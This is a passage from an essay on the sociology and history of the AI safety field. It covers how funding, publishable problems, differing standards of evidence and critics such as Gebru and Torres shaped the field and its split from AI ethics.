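Elon Musk's grants could not have caused the shift that Selman described, because he spoke before anyone had applied for them. Winning a grant did not mean agreeing, either. Dietterich won one in 2015, the same year he published his doubts about an intelligence explosion. Working for a large company also does not explain who dismissed the risk. LeCun at Facebook and Ng at Baidu dismissed it, but Horvitz at Microsoft and Shane Legg at Google did not. Money probably mattered more afterward, because it let students and junior researchers make a career of the subject.

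Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community grew. They describe four practices that reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their imagined example, a student joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and follows safety research through the community's forums. They also describe how a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spread the community's ideas in 2022, before his exchange went bankrupt.

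This is a plausible account of recruitment, but it cannot explain why established researchers such as Selman engaged before most of this structure existed. To show that the practices cause people to join, a study would also need to follow students who met the same ideas and did not join. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot say whether AI ethics grows in a similar way. Shazeda Ahmed is also a critic of the community. The podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents her as arguing that the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency. A community can have both group habits and good arguments, but her position as a critic may make her quicker to see the habits.

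The explanation based on publishable problems fits 2016 well. Krueger recalls that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy. Strangers at conferences stopped mocking him and treated safety as one more specialty, but they did not accept that they were in danger. When he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said it sounded interesting and went back to talking about their own work.

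The two groups also had different standards of evidence. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that mainstream AI rewards good average performance, while safety research has to rule out rare disasters. A program that works 99.9 percent of the time is a success by the first standard and may be unacceptable by the second. Before 2016, people who worried about superintelligence had few results that reviewers at a machine learning conference knew how to judge.

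Safety research still has weaknesses that could put off mainstream researchers. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, though with so few papers the true share could be as high as 28 percent. He did not compare them with mainstream papers, so the result does not show that safety papers are worse. He also coded the papers himself and was proposing his own code of conduct as the remedy. One possible reason for such weaknesses, given in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, is that researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside universities, which freed them from academic habits but may also have deprived them of some of academia's strengths.

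### How safety and ethics separated

AI ethics here means research on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Krueger traces the split between this field and AI safety to the period when Kate Crawford called superintelligence a distraction. People increasingly treated attention to one set of problems as attention taken from the other.

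The names "safety" and "ethics" made the division look more natural than it was. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, research on biased court software is safety research. They argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with the definition. The word "ethics" doesn't separate the two kinds of work either, because a duty to protect future generations is also an ethical claim.

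Some critics of the safety community dispute its motives as well as its priorities. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in facial analysis, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. She then founded an institute, DAIR, which according to TIME studies the poorly paid workers behind AI systems. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on the ideas that drive companies to build artificial general intelligence. DAIR's website introduces the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers several overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

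Gebru and Torres make two separate claims. One, according to their abstract as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, is that engineers can test the safety of a system with a specific use, but cannot properly test one as undefined as general AI. Many safety researchers would agree. Navaie, for example, writes that no finite set of tests could fully assure the safety of a general-purpose system. The strength of this argument does not depend on who makes it or why.

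They also claim that the values behind the pursuit of general AI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. This fits parts of the history, since Bostrom published his early work on existential risk in a journal that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. It fits Wiener, Russell and Hinton much less well, and it does not explain why a machine learning researcher would have signed a letter in 2015. An idea's origins also cannot show that any of the four premises is false. Gebru's institute works on present harms, and Torres is a former longtermist who became a critic, so both had reasons to stress what the movements share. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of general AI, including LeCun as well as Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

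People can be concerned about present harms without dismissing future ones. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains that the organisation works on current problems and takes long-term risks seriously, but objects when general AI becomes the sole focus. Concern for present harms also explains little of the dismissal within AI itself. Ng and LeCun had spent their careers building the technology and thought that fear of extinction could hold it back. Of the five panel members, Etzioni best fits the present-harms explanation. In 2024 he launched TrueMedia, a non-profit that detected AI-generated fakes in election campaigns.
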